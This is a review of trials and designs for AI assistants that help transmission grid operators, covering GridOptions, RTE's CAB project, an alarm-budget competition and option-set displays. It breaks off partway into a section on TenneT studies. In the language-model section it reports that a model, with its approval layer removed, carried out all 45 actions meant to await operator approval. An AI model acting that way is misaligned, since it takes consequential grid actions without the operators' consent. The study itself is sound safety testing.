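# Human-in-the-loop experiments with AI assistants for transmission grid operators

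## Grid control rooms, AI assistants and the trials so far

A transmission grid carries electricity at high voltage from power stations, wind farms and solar parks to the cities and industries that use it. Companies called transmission system operators (TSOs), such as RTE in France and TenneT in the Netherlands and Germany, run these grids. In a TSO's control room, a few people, called operators, keep power flows within the equipment's limits around the clock. An AI assistant is software that proposes actions or raises warnings while the operator decides what to do. It may use a trained model, an optimiser or both. A human-in-the-loop trial records how real operators, or experts with comparable knowledge, work with such an assistant.

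### The studies so far

There have been very few human-in-the-loop trials of AI assistants for grid operators, and they have been small. *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of a recommender called ACAT with a single participant at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory with its own simulated control room. A second PNNL paper, *Human-Centric Contingency Analysis Metrics for Evaluating Operator Performance and Trust* (Anderson, Jefferson and colleagues, 2023), covers experiments with operations engineering staff. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) evaluates GridOptions in TenneT's working control room. The tool proposes ways to relieve overloads expected within the next 24 hours.

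Other work has involved operators without testing a finished assistant on them. *Combining User Centered Design and System Engineering* (Amokrane-Ferka, Rousseaux and colleagues, 2026), a 2024 conference paper posted two years later, describes workshops in which operators commented on scenarios and screen mock-ups. The final prototype had not yet been evaluated. AI4REALNET, a European project on power grids, railways and air traffic, has written protocols for trials. The project's official report up to September 2025, CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, lists 62 indicators and 12 test scenarios but no results from operators.

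A third group of studies has no human participants. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) presents an assistant built on an agent that its developers had first trained to run a grid alone. Mussi, Losapio and colleagues (2024) mention the Learning to Run a Power Network competition in *Position paper on AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility*. In one edition, a computer scored AI agents partly on whether they raised an alarm when they could not solve a problem.

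| Kind of study | Who | Year | Tool | Participants | Setting | Comparison without the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | Wenskovitch and colleagues (PNNL) | 2022 | ACAT | 1 research engineer with control-room expertise | Simulated control room | Yes |
| Trial | Anderson and colleagues (PNNL) | 2023 | Recommender of the same type | Operations engineering staff | Simulated test grid with 118 nodes | Yes |
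| Trial | Viebahn and colleagues (TenneT) | 2025 | GridOptions | 8 senior operators, 3 of them also in a second round | Working control room | No |
| Design workshops | Amokrane-Ferka and colleagues (RTE and partners) | 2024 | CAB assistant, as scenarios and mock-ups | Operators and experts from four industries | Workshops | No |
| Test protocol | CORDIS (AI4REALNET) | 2025 | Assistants on a shared platform | None reported by September 2025 | Simulated grid, railway and air traffic | Not applicable |
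| Computer-only | *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* | 2023 | Assistant built on an autonomous agent | None | Simulated grid | Not applicable |
| Computer-only | Power-network competition, in Mussi and colleagues | 2022 | Competing agents that raise alarms | None | Simulated grid | Not applicable |

The two PNNL papers share most of their authors and use a similar recommender, so it would be unsafe to count them as independent evidence. The 2022 trial had one participant, who was not a working operator, while the TenneT evaluation had eight working operators. The PNNL researchers compared work with and without the assistant, but their participants were engineers. The TenneT evaluation made no such comparison. None of these studies clearly compares how working operators do with and without an assistant.

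Part of the reason is that there are few operators to recruit. GridOptions had only eight users, so TenneT could not have recruited a ninth. *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026) describes training for operators from four utilities in PNNL's simulated control room. That work measured how well they perceived, understood and anticipated the state of the grid, but it did not test an assistant.

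### Keeping the grid ready for the next failure

Automatic controls handle only a small part of grid operation. *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024), a PNNL review of American practice, reports that operators take most control actions themselves. They switch equipment remotely or send a crew to do it by hand, and they agree each step by voice with field staff and neighbouring control centres. During a shift, they monitor alarms and thousands of measurements that arrive every few seconds, take lines out of service for maintenance, keep voltages within their limits and use a checklist to hand over to the next shift.

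Transmission grid operators spend much of their attention on failures that have not happened. A contingency is the possible loss of a piece of equipment, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. A grid is N-1 secure if everything stays within its limits after any single loss. Congestion means that a line or transformer carries more power than its limit, or would do so after a failure, so an operator can have a congestion problem while every reading on the screen is normal.

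Anderson and colleagues give an example from a synthetic training grid. Three lines run side by side between two substations. One is out of service, and each of the other two carries 70% of its limit. If either fails, the other has to carry both loads, which is 140% of its limit. Protective relays would then disconnect that line too, and its power would move onto other lines, which could overload in turn. A regional blackout can start this way. An experienced operator does this sum mentally and then checks it against the contingency analysis, software that removes each piece of equipment in turn from a model of the present grid and recalculates the flows. In this example, the software calculates an overload of 34.8%, close to the mental estimate of 40%. North American rules require such an assessment every 30 minutes, and most utilities run one every five minutes. For a grid as large as western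 North America's, a single run can cover more than 9,000 contingencies.

Operators remove congestion through remedial actions, and they try the free ones first. These include switching lines in or out, switching the devices that raise or lower voltage, and changing the voltage settings of generators. In the example, if the third line can return to service, the same power spreads over three lines at about 47% each (assuming identical lines), and losing any one leaves the other two at 70%. Operators can also reroute power by changing how lines connect inside a substation. All such switching is called topological action.

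In redispatching, which costs money, the operator has some power plants produce less and others more, or curtails wind and solar output, until the flow is safe. If two identical lines are the only route for the power, each can be loaded to at most 50% of its capacity, so that one can carry everything if the other fails. The last resort is load shedding, which cuts off customers.

Timing limits the choice of remedies as much as cost does. Writing from RTE's research department, Marot, Rozier and colleagues point out in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020) that switching is quick, while starting a power plant can take hours. Operators can therefore leave some remedies until a line has failed, but they have to start others well before any failure.

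Contingency analysis identifies problems, but operators must work out the remedies. At RTE, operators mostly explore solutions by hand, guided by experience, and test them in a simulation tool. The PNNL review describes the same habit as recognition-primed decision-making, a model that the psychologist Gary Klein first developed by studying firefighters. In this model, an expert recognises a familiar pattern, thinks of one plausible action, simulates it mentally and considers another only if the first fails. An assistant that shows several options at once therefore changes how operators think, as well as how fast they work.

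According to the same review, American operators usually come from line crews, substations or naval reactors, distrust new tools and demand great consistency from them. Power-system engineers tend to welcome novelty and look for the optimal answer. RTE describes its operators as highly trained engineers. Results from an engineer in Washington State, or from a French control room, may not carry over to operators elsewhere.

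### Why TSOs want assistants

Computer assistance for operators is an old idea. Mussi and colleagues mention SPARSE, an expert system for operators of substation control centres that was described in a 1993 publication. Current work responds to changes in the grid. Wind and solar output varies with the weather, so flows shift more often and forecasts matter more. The equipment is ageing, and public opposition slows the building of new lines. Operators therefore run the grid closer to its limits, which leaves less room to correct a wrong estimate.

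Control rooms have typically added another application, and often another screen, for each new need. Marot and colleagues consider this manageable for up to about ten applications. Beyond that, operators have to rank and connect alarms from programs that do not exchange information, across dozens of screens, before they can think about a remedy. They expect the volume of relevant data to grow by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Experience also becomes less useful when power flows change character within a year, and an operator can already need months to learn a different part of the grid.

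RTE hopes that assistants will let operators use at least twice as much of the grid's flexibility as they do now, and limit the growth in operating costs to a few per cent when those costs might otherwise double. RTE, a transmission system operator (TSO), made these projections before any trial. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission funds similar AI tools to support operators in real time.

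### RTE's proposal

Much of the European work shares the ideas in a paper by Marot and colleagues that first appeared in December 2020 and was revised for conference proceedings in 2022. They define an assistant as an artificial agent that helps with part of a user's daily tasks, makes that work more efficient and still develops the user's skills. The last condition is unusual for control-room software and hard to test in a study that lasts a few days.

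Their design has two main parts. The first, hypervision, gives operators a single interface organised around tasks, so they no longer have to watch alarms across many programs. In the two-line example, the operator would see one item, a possible overload, with its urgency, the relevant measurements and some candidate remedies, while the programs supplying this information would run in the background. The second, two-way interaction, lets the operator question the assistant, explore alternatives and correct it. The assistant learns from these exchanges and adapts.

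Marot and colleagues borrow psychology's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. The assistant would offer quick suggestions in familiar situations and help the operator explore in unfamiliar ones, but the operator would make the final decision. They warn that operators may come to rely on persuasive recommendations. Operators may also lose their knowledge of the grid through lack of practice, which could be catastrophic when the assistant fails. They base the proposal on research in other fields and offer no evidence from operators that the design works or avoids these dangers.

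When the paper appeared, RTE had already joined CAB, a larger project with a similar aim. The French research institute IRT SystemX (2020) announced the 48-month project in October 2020, with RTE, the railway company SNCF, the telecoms company Orange and the aircraft maker Dassault Aviation, to build a demonstrator of a two-way assistant. The workshops that Amokrane-Ferka and colleagues describe were part of CAB. According to IRT SystemX's *Revolutionizing the supervision and control of critical systems*, CAB's software platform, InteractiveAI, went to RTE and became the technical base of AI4REALNET, in which both RTE and TenneT take part. PNNL's trials came from separate American research on how operators make decisions.

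### Who decides and who acts

RTE's researchers rejected a fully autonomous grid because they saw no machine that could coordinate with others, explain itself and answer for the outcome as people do. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, a paper from AI4REALNET, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues distinguish three ways that people and AI could still divide the work.

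In assistance mode, the AI gathers and combines information and may recommend actions, while the operator makes and carries out every decision. GridOptions works this way, and so did ACAT in the PNNL trial.

In teaming, the operator and the AI work out a solution over several rounds, with information passing both ways. The operator might reject a proposed redispatch, ask for one that doesn't change a certain power plant's output, and then alter the new proposal. The version in the AI4REALNET framework also lets the AI take some actions itself, so each must know what the other is doing. Teaming can also lead to co-learning, in which the operator's knowledge and the AI's behaviour both improve through the shared work. CORDIS calls the whole middle level "co-learning", but an operator and an AI may solve a problem together without learning anything from it.

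Under autonomous control, the AI carries out whole functions, and the operator directs them and steps in when something fails. Leyli-abadi and colleagues hold that the right division of work depends on the task, the situation and the law, so they do not recommend that every control room progress through all three modes. For GridOptions, they want proof of reliability before anyone tries a more advanced mode.

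### Four things a trial can measure

Researchers testing whether an assistant helps usually measure the operator's trust, acceptance, workload and reliance. Trust is the operator's belief that the assistant will help. Acceptance is willingness to use it in daily work. Workload is the mental effort the task demands. Reliance is what the operator does with the advice. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice.

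Suppose an assistant proposes a switching action for the two overloaded lines, but the action would create a new overload elsewhere if a transformer failed. One operator trusts the assistant, accepts the proposal within seconds and reports little effort. A second is suspicious, spends ten minutes on simulations, finds the flaw and reports a tiring task. The first session looks better on trust and workload but leaves the grid less secure. If the advice had been right, the second operator's checks would have taken time without any benefit. Measuring acceptance would not be enough either, since an operator may gladly keep a tool as a second opinion but seldom follow its advice.

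The trials also differ in how they measure trust and workload. The PNNL and TenneT researchers both adapted a trust questionnaire by Madsen and Gregor, which covers, among other things, whether a system seems understandable, competent and reliable. TenneT's version also covers acceptance, so a single score from it mixes the two. For workload, TenneT used NASA-TLX, on which people rate mental, physical and time demand, effort, frustration and their own performance. PNNL used heart rate variability, which tends to fall as mental load rises. Ratings given after a session and heart rate variability measured during it can give different results, and neither shows whether the operator followed the assistant's advice.

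Measuring operators' reliance on an assistant requires a log of what the assistant proposed and what the operator then did, and an independent judgement of whether each proposal was sound. A trial can reveal over-reliance only if some of the advice is wrong.

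## Choosing what the assistant shows the operator

Trial designers have to decide what form the assistant's advice will take before they can record what operators do with it. The assistant can warn of coming trouble and leave the remedy to the operator. It can recommend an action, perhaps with ranked alternatives. Or it can present several different plans without choosing between them. This choice limits what researchers can learn from the trial. For example, they can't study whether operators follow wrong recommendations if the assistant doesn't make any.

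An invented example makes the difference easier to see. At 17:20, the forecast for 18:00 shows that if one line fails, its neighbour will carry 112% of its limit. The operator could respond in several ways:

| Plan (all figures invented) | Highest loading after any single failure | Extra cost | Switchings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 112% | €0 | 0 |
| A: split substation North | 93% | €0 | 2 |
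| B: split substations East and South | 88% | €0 | 6 |
| C: redispatch 80 MW | 97% | €12,000 | 0 |

To split a substation, operators open a coupler, the switch that joins two busbars (the metal bars to which the lines connect). Power can then no longer cross between the two halves, so it takes other routes through the grid. Plan A looks attractive because it costs nothing, takes two switchings and leaves a fair margin. But a maintenance crew is working at North this evening, so nobody may switch there. The operator knows about the crew, but the assistant has no data on it.

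### Warnings and the attention budget

RTE ran a public competition on warnings in 2021, which drew 100 participants. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2022) describes its rules and results. Each participant entered an AI agent that ran a simulated grid by itself. The grid was about a third of a standard 118-node test network. The agent had to get through 24 one-week scenarios in five-minute steps, while a simulated opponent disconnected roughly one line a day for two to eight hours. Besides switching and redispatching, the agent could raise an alarm when it had little confidence in its own actions, and it had to specify one of three regions of the grid in the alarm.

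An agent that raised alarms all day would never miss a failure, but operators would soon stop listening. The organisers therefore modelled the operator's attention as a budget, α, which changes at every step *t*:

- after an alarm, α(*t*+1) = α(*t*) − 1
- otherwise, α(*t*+1) = α(*t*) + 1.5/288, up to a maximum of 3

A day has 288 steps, so the budget recovers by 1.5 a day. Each alarm uses 1 unit of the budget, and the agent can raise an alarm only if at least that much is left. With a full budget it can raise three in a row, and after that it has to wait 16 hours for each additional alarm.

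The scoring rewards good timing. The organisers took 35 minutes as the ideal notice, enough for an operator to study the problem, and counted an alarm as valid only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before a blackout. A week without a blackout earns 100 points. A blackout without a valid alarm costs 200. If a valid alarm came *m* minutes before the blackout, the published formula gives:

100 × (1 − |35 − *m*| / 25) × *F*

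Here *F* is 1 if the alarm was for the right region and 0.67 if it was not. An alarm raised 45 minutes ahead therefore earns 60 points for the right region and about 40 for a wrong one. This alarm score made up 30% of the total, and the cost of operating the grid the other 70%.

The scores that Marot and colleagues list for individual alarms fit this formula only if the timing term is squared, which would give the same 45-minute alarm 84 points. If the organisers used that version, eight of the nine valid alarms from the two best agents named the wrong region. This would be consistent with the organisers' conclusion that neither agent was trustworthy, because both were too imprecise about when and where the grid would fail.

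Both agents kept the grid running in 16 of the 24 weeks. The winner gave a valid alarm before five of its eight blackouts, and the runner-up before four. The winner searched up to four actions ahead and raised an alarm only when no sequence it found would clear the overload. The runner-up reacted more quickly to each new overload. In one January week, this led it to raise its last alarm 75 minutes before the blackout, too early to count, and it had no budget left for another.

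A side experiment in the same paper shows that it is harder to warn of an agent's failures in advance when the agent copes well with ordinary trouble. The researchers wrote a simple rule that raises an alarm whenever one line is out and another is overloaded. The rule gave valid alarms in 14 of 24 scenarios when paired with an agent that did nothing, but in only 10 with an agent that took corrective action, partly because it used its alarm budget on overloads that the agent then fixed. An improved rule, which also simulated the next line losses, gave valid alarms in 21 scenarios with the passive agent and 13 with the active one.

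No human responded to the alarms, which had no effect in the simulation, and the organisers chose the 35 minutes and the budget figures themselves. The budget also recovers at the same rate whether or not the last alarm was useful, and a week without a blackout earns 100 points regardless of the number of false alarms. A real operator who had interrupted other work for two false alarms would probably take the next one less seriously. The competition measured how well software predicts its own failure when its alarms are limited. That result is useful before a trial with operators but cannot replace one.

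For the overload at 18:00, the alarm would appear only if the agent had little confidence in every remedy it had found. The operator would see a region and a time, and would have 40 minutes to work out plan B or plan C by hand. The missing information about the crew does no harm here, because the assistant proposes nothing. Operators are also used to warnings, since control-room software has long pointed out problems. Warnings also guard against the out-of-the-loop effect, in which people who supervise a reliable machine drift away from the task and cannot take over when it fails. However, if the alarm comes late, or if plan C needs a power station that takes an hour to respond, the operator has too little time left to fix the problem.

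### Recommendations from an agent trained to act alone

The recommending assistants of the early 2020s grew out of attempts at full automation. In reinforcement learning, an agent improves by trial and error in a simulator, guided by a numerical reward. In *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022), Dorfer, Fuxjäger and colleagues trained an agent to choose switching actions using AlphaZero, a method first known for playing chess and Go. On a simulated grid, doing nothing kept the system running for about 19% of the time steps, and redispatching alone for 74.5%. The agent's first choice of switching action, without search or redispatching, reached 50%. Combining switching with redispatching reached 82% and cut redispatching costs by 60% compared with redispatching alone.

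A year later, *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* used the same agent as an assistant. When a monitoring program detects an unsafe state, such as a line about to exceed its limit, the agent searches through possible actions and sequences of actions in simulation. It ranks those that would clear the overload and shows the operator the best in less than three seconds. The operator then tests candidates in a load-flow simulation, which calculates how power would flow through the changed grid, and can check whether the grid would withstand a further failure. Once satisfied, the operator confirms one candidate, the software applies it, and monitoring resumes.

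Speed is the best argument for this display. When a line has just tripped and its neighbour is overheating, an operator has minutes to respond, and getting a good candidate action after three seconds leaves nearly all of that time for checking it. A single suggestion also fits operators' habit of testing one plausible action at a time.

In the example, Plan A is at the top of the list, at 93%, €0 and two switchings. The operator simulates it and also gets 93%, because the simulation has no more information about the crew than the agent had. A tired operator may then confirm the plan. An operator who remembers the crew looks further down the list, but a ranking by a single score can easily fill up with near-copies of the top plan. The next three entries may be other ways of splitting North, in which case the assistant has little more to offer.

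The developers found a similar weakness when they tested the assistant's robustness. They drew up switching plans for one forecast, then changed the conditions so that all wind farms produced 10% more or less than predicted, or wind power shifted by 25% between the east and the west of the grid. More than three quarters of the switching actions still reduced congestion, but a small share made the overloads much worse than doing nothing would have. An operator who had simulated these harmful actions on the original forecast would have seen nothing wrong with most of them, so having the operator check actions first is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. The developers proposed adding such a robustness test to the assistant.

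Ranking also hides trade-offs. Dorfer and colleagues found that the agent's top switching action was the best one to combine with redispatching in only 65% of cases, so their combined version keeps the top five switching candidates and works out a separate redispatch for each. The 2023 assistant's planning tool adds a preference setting between 0 (redispatching only) and 1 (switching only). At 0.5, it needed about a fifth as much redispatching as at 0 and 57% as much switching as at 1. At 1, about 5% of the original congestion remained, compared with less than 0.5% at the settings between 0 and 1. By running the tool at several settings, a planner gets several plans for the same day instead of a single recommendation.

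Newer agents extend this approach. The method in *Towards Efficient Multi-Objective Optimisation for Real-World Power Grid Topology Control* (El Manyari, 2025) combines a learned agent with a fast planning phase that weighs several objectives. On historical data from TenneT, it produced day-ahead plans in four to seven minutes. Unlike the 2023 assistant, it uses real grid data and treats trade-offs explicitly, but it too was tested without operators. Other recent agents, built on language models, choose which analysis to run for the operator.

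### Option sets: how GridOptions builds its list

TenneT started from the idea of several plans. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues describe the first version of its tool in *GridOptions Tool*. This version covers a part of the Dutch 110 kV grid with nine controllable substations, where new solar parks have changed the usual flows. Each of the tool's strategies fixes the topology (the arrangement of the substations' connections) for every time step of the coming day.

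The software first calculates the flows for every topology within its scope at every time step, with all equipment in service and after each single failure. It uses a simplified linear calculation (the DC approximation) so that it can cover them all. To limit the number of topologies, it allows at most three open couplers at a time and drops any topology in which a single failure would cut off part of the grid.

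A filter then keeps the topologies that stay within limits for long stretches of the day, because these are more useful to an operator than ones that work only briefly. It also ensures that every time step has enough topologies to choose from.

Next comes the optimisation, which tries to minimise five things at once:

- the loading of lines with everything in service
- their loading after a single failure
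- the number of moments in the day at which anyone has to switch
- the number of open couplers
- the amount of switching between one topology and the next

These goals conflict, and no formula can say how much extra loading one avoided switching is worth. The algorithm therefore draws many random sets of weights. For each set, it gives every possible move from one time step to the next a cost,

*c* = *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*₅*c*₅

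where each *c* on the right measures one of the five goals and each *w* is its weight. It then looks for the cheapest path through the day, much as a route planner looks for the shortest road. Heavy weights on switching produce a strategy that hardly touches the grid, and heavy weights on loading produce one with a larger safety margin.

This yields far more strategies than anyone could read. The software sorts them by the substations they use, which usually gives four or five groups. From each group it takes the best strategy on each goal, the best on average and a few with the fewest switching moments, leaving about 20 to 30 in total. The power-system software that TenneT uses in operation then checks their flows with a full calculation, and a dashboard lists the strategies in a table. For each hour of the day, the operator sees the highest loading with and without a failure, the number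 of substations to change and the number of open couplers. High loadings are marked in yellow and red. The operator can also open the detailed results of any strategy.

The sorting by substation is what makes this a quality-diversity method. Ordinary multi-objective optimisation looks for Pareto-optimal plans: a plan is Pareto-optimal if no other plan is at least as good on every goal and better on one. Plans A, B and C in the example all qualify. But so might six other ways of splitting North, each a little better on loading and a little worse on switching, and the maintenance crew rules out all of them together. A quality-diversity method keeps the best plans *of each kind*, so plan B stays on the list however many variants of plan A there are. The operator crosses out A and weighs B's six switchings against C's €12,000. (The first version of GridOptions would not have offered C, since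 it handles only substations. It also works with the next day's forecast, the evening before.)

Viebahn and colleagues feared that with a new list every day, operators would have to understand 20 or more unfamiliar strategies each evening before they could use any of them. Calculating a new list was also slow. In the first deployment, the tool therefore used a fixed shortlist instead of the daily list originally intended. It recalculated the flows for these strategies every day, and the team planned to revise the list about once a month after going through new strategies with the operators. A shortlist lets operators get to know each strategy, but on an unusual day the best remedy may not be on it.

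Later work has mostly made the search faster or more complete. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (2026) presents a method that finds every Pareto-optimal plan for a day, judged on four objectives from TenneT's practice. The paper covers one highly congested day, on which every plan without overloads after a single failure kept the grid out of its normal arrangement for long periods. However, a complete list of plans does not help operators choose one.

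Time is the tighter limit at Elia Group, which owns grid companies in Belgium and Germany. German planners have about 45 minutes for switching measures, and Belgian planners try to finish in less than 30. Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut (2026), in *Transmission Topology Optimization Using Accelerated MapElites*, built a tool that delivers its options within 15 minutes, so that people have time to review them. It sorts candidate topologies into 552 cells by how many lines they disconnect, how many substations they split and how many connections they move, and compares candidates only within the same cell. In three minutes, it tried more than 500,000 topologies on each of two real grids. Fast approximate methods need a strict check afterwards. On one of the grids, only 16.9% of the candidates passed the full calculation.

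The results for the two grids make a good case for showing operators more than the best plan. On one grid, the best plan disconnected two lines and split two substations, which cut the total overload after the worst single failures from 2,637 to 905 MW. Another plan reached 918 MW with the two disconnections alone. The 13 MW difference is about the size of a forecast error, and Westerbeck and colleagues expect operators to prefer the simpler plan. A tool that showed only the best plan would have hidden it. On the other grid, no single action helped, but combinations reduced the overload from 1,269 to about 160 MW. An operator who tests one action at a time by hand would discard every action in such a combination.

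By May 2026, planners at two European TSOs were evaluating the tool, but there were no results yet on how they used it. Operators had already helped shape the search. For *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids* (Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues, 2026), researchers from Elia Group, TenneT and a German research centre showed operators proposed topologies and asked whether they would switch to them and, if not, why. The researchers turned the answers into rules for the software. In the example, "a crew is working there" could become such a rule if somebody feeds the maintenance schedule into the tool.

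### Evidence for and against each option

If an assistant lists several plans, its designers must still decide what to show the operator about each one. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that most decision aids do this badly because they name the best answer and then try to persuade people that it is right. He says people either fixate on the answer or dismiss it, and the explanation is useless to those who dismiss it. Miller proposes "evaluative AI", in which the person decides which options to examine and the tool gives evidence for and against each one. The tool may narrow down the options, but it does not have to pick one.

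His example is a skin lesion with seven possible diagnoses. The tool narrows these to three. For one of them, a type of skin cancer, it lists the lesion's position, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence in favour, and its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against. The doctor can ask for the evidence on the other diagnoses too, and then decides.

For the overload at 18:00, the entry for plan B might list its 88% loading as a point in favour, and its six switchings and an arrangement the control room has not used this year as points against. Plan C keeps the grid in its normal state but leaves a margin of only three percentage points. An operator could also propose another plan, such as splitting East and redispatching only 40 MW, and the tool would return its consequences, for example 95% loading, a cost of €6,000 and three switchings (these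 figures are also invented).

Leyli-abadi and colleagues, who include the lead developer of GridOptions, call the tool an application of evaluative AI. It shows several plans with their advantages and disadvantages, but in the version they describe, operators cannot enter their own remedy and compare it with the others. Miller's proposal depends on the person's control over which ideas to test, so GridOptions carries out about half of it. That version also gives no uncertainty figures, so an operator cannot tell whether a difference of 13 MW between two plans is meaningful.

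Miller draws on experiments in which explanations failed to reduce over-reliance and sometimes increased it. In some of them, making people decide before they saw the recommendation helped a little, though participants liked that design least. Miller acknowledges that these experiments mostly tested members of the general public on low-stakes tasks, so they are weak evidence about grid operators. One study he cites did involve professionals, who were trainee anaesthetists. Trainees who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions settled on an idea quickly and then looked for evidence against it. If operators are similar, showing them three plans with honest objections to each may help them more than showing them 25 plans with full statistics.

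Miller also warns that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing evidence takes more mental effort than accepting an answer. He recommends the approach for important decisions that come up rarely and leave time to think. Day-ahead planning fits that description, but operators have little time to think when a line has just tripped. A control room may therefore need recommendations for the next five minutes and option sets for tomorrow, and a trial of one would provide little evidence about the other. Miller's recommendation does not establish whether option sets make operators less likely to follow bad advice.

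### Language-model assistants

Assistants built on large language models let operators ask for any of these displays in plain language. As of late 2026, no trial of such an assistant with grid operators appears to have been published. *eGridGPT* (2024), from the US national laboratory NREL, introduced its assistant as a concept, and Choi's *Control Room of the Future* (2026) shows an alarm dashboard later developed from it. In PNNL's *GridCoPilot for Thermal Events* (2026), a language model turns questions about heatwaves and cold spells into database queries.

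*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) reports the most thorough test so far, though it had no human participants. The researchers connected a language model to a simulation of the Greek transmission grid. The model selects an analysis, conventional software does the calculation, and a separate layer of code inserts the numbers into the answer and blocks any action with outside effects until the operator approves it. The assistant completed 93.7% of 590 benchmark runs, and the layer blocked every unapproved action. When the researchers removed the layer, the same model carried out all 45 actions that should have waited for approval.

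Operators could easily miss the remaining errors. In 11 of 310 runs, the model requested the wrong data, usually from the wrong source or for the wrong time. For instance, it answered a question about tomorrow's demand with the generation forecast. The number was genuine and correctly labelled, but it was the answer to a different question. Mylonas and colleagues next plan to test whether operators notice such errors, in a simulated control room where the same people work with and without the assistant.

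## Finding out what operators need explained

Suppose the operator facing the overload at 18:00 is considering plan B, which splits substations East and South. An assistant could explain that its algorithm listed this plan because it gave heavy weight to low line loadings and little to the number of switchings. It could show that after the plan's six switchings, the worst single failure would leave a line at 88% of its limit. Or it could explain what caused the overload, for instance that the latest forecast raised the output of a nearby wind farm (an invented cause). The term "explainable AI" mostly refers to explaining the algorithm. Each explanation takes up screen space and the operator's time, so designers try to find out before a trial which ones operators would use.

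RTE and its partners in the CAB project used mainly workshops to find out what operators need explained. At TenneT, a design student watched operators at work and questioned them between tasks.

### The CAB workshops

CAB stands for Cockpit and Bidirectional Assistant. IRT SystemX named explainability as one of the main scientific obstacles when it announced the project. The assistant had to suit four professions: grid operators at RTE, railway supervisors at SNCF, telecoms and IT supervisors at Orange, and pilots of Dassault Aviation's business jets. Amokrane-Ferka and colleagues describe how the designers alternated between holding workshops with these users and revising the software's architecture.

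The first round examined the context in which operators would use an assistant. Each company studied its operators through observation, documents and in-depth interviews, and noted their tasks, tools, procedures and difficulties. Operators, or experts who knew the work, then met in four workshops, one for each profession, to discuss how an assistant could help. The professions' shared needs included the display of certain data, information about the context of a problem, and a division of tasks between the operator and the assistant.

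The designers then had to agree on common terms. RTE calls a problem on the grid a "constraint", SNCF and Orange speak of an "incident", and Dassault Aviation of a "failure". The designers chose "event" for all of these, and "solution" for what RTE calls a *parade* (a remedial action). They wrote 12 general scenarios for the assistant, but at first developed only one, managing an event. This scenario raised questions that matter for explanation, such as when the operator should learn of the event and whether the operator or the assistant should start the exchange.

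In the second round, the designers turned this scenario into a concrete case for each profession and asked operators whether it was realistic and useful. RTE's case began with a possible overload on a power line, for which the assistant recommended solutions. Operators confirmed most of the functions and corrected others. After their comments, the designers split "determine the context" into one function for time and another for place, and "recommend" into "recommend a procedure" and "recommend a solution". The second split may reflect the mix of professions, since a pilot with a failed engine follows a set procedure, whereas a grid operator often has to work out a remedy for that day's grid.

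The third round was about interaction. The designers brought a bare screen layout with four main zones, and diagrams marking each moment when the operator would use the assistant. In four more workshops, operators checked the layout and said what information they wanted in it. This round produced functions such as consulting an event, comparing recommendations and applying one.

Amokrane-Ferka and colleagues also adopted the rule that the assistant gives recommendations, or information about the context, when the operator asks for them. The operator can then apply one of the recommendations or propose another solution. They describe this rule as a principle they put into practice, not as a demand from the operators. According to the paper, the functional design that preceded the second round already had the assistant giving help on request. Operators may have suggested the idea in the first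 workshops, or they may simply not have objected to it later.

For the last round, the designers made more detailed mock-ups with data from each profession, and the participants from the interaction workshops judged them in person. Inviting the same people helped the designers check that they had understood the earlier comments. But because these participants had helped design the screen, the round was a weaker test of whether a newcomer would understand it.

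Amokrane-Ferka and colleagues give no number of operators, quote none of them and do not list the concepts that they corrected. They refer to a 2023 French conference paper by Zouinar and colleagues for details of the workshops. Their paper is good evidence that operators accepted the outline of the assistant, but weak evidence about explanation. They mention "explanations" as one kind of help that the assistant gives, but do not indicate what these would explain or whether RTE's operators wanted the same ones as the pilots.

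The next step was to evaluate the final prototype with end users. IRT SystemX had also said that CAB's purpose was to "define and evaluate" an intelligent cockpit. As of late 2026, no results from such an evaluation appear to be public, in French or in English. IRT SystemX lists the project as completed. In its September 2025 account of the outcome, it mentions the InteractiveAI platform, four technology transfers and eight scientific papers, but no findings from operators. The partners may have evaluated the prototype without publishing the results.

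In a related project, Sahel, Mackay and Marot (2023, *Creating StoryLines*) looked more closely at how operators reason. They worked with French grid operators for two years, as part of a larger project on two-way assistance. They concentrated on the handover between shifts, when operators already tell a colleague what state the grid is in and what they expect to happen. They and the operators designed StoryLines, an interactive timeline on which operators collect information from different tools, record reminders and pass both on to the next shift. The timeline also keeps the reasons for decisions, which would otherwise be lost. Sahel's 2024 doctoral thesis covers participatory design with grid operators.

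Handovers are a promising place to study explanation because one expert explains the grid to another without any AI involved. What operators tell a colleague is a reasonable first guess at what they would want an assistant to explain, though it may be incomplete because colleagues don't need to state knowledge they share.

### Two half-shifts at TenneT

TenneT's researchers started with the operators' ordinary work. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) reports two think-aloud sessions in TenneT's control room, in which operators described their reasoning as they worked. Koster's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (2025), gives the details.

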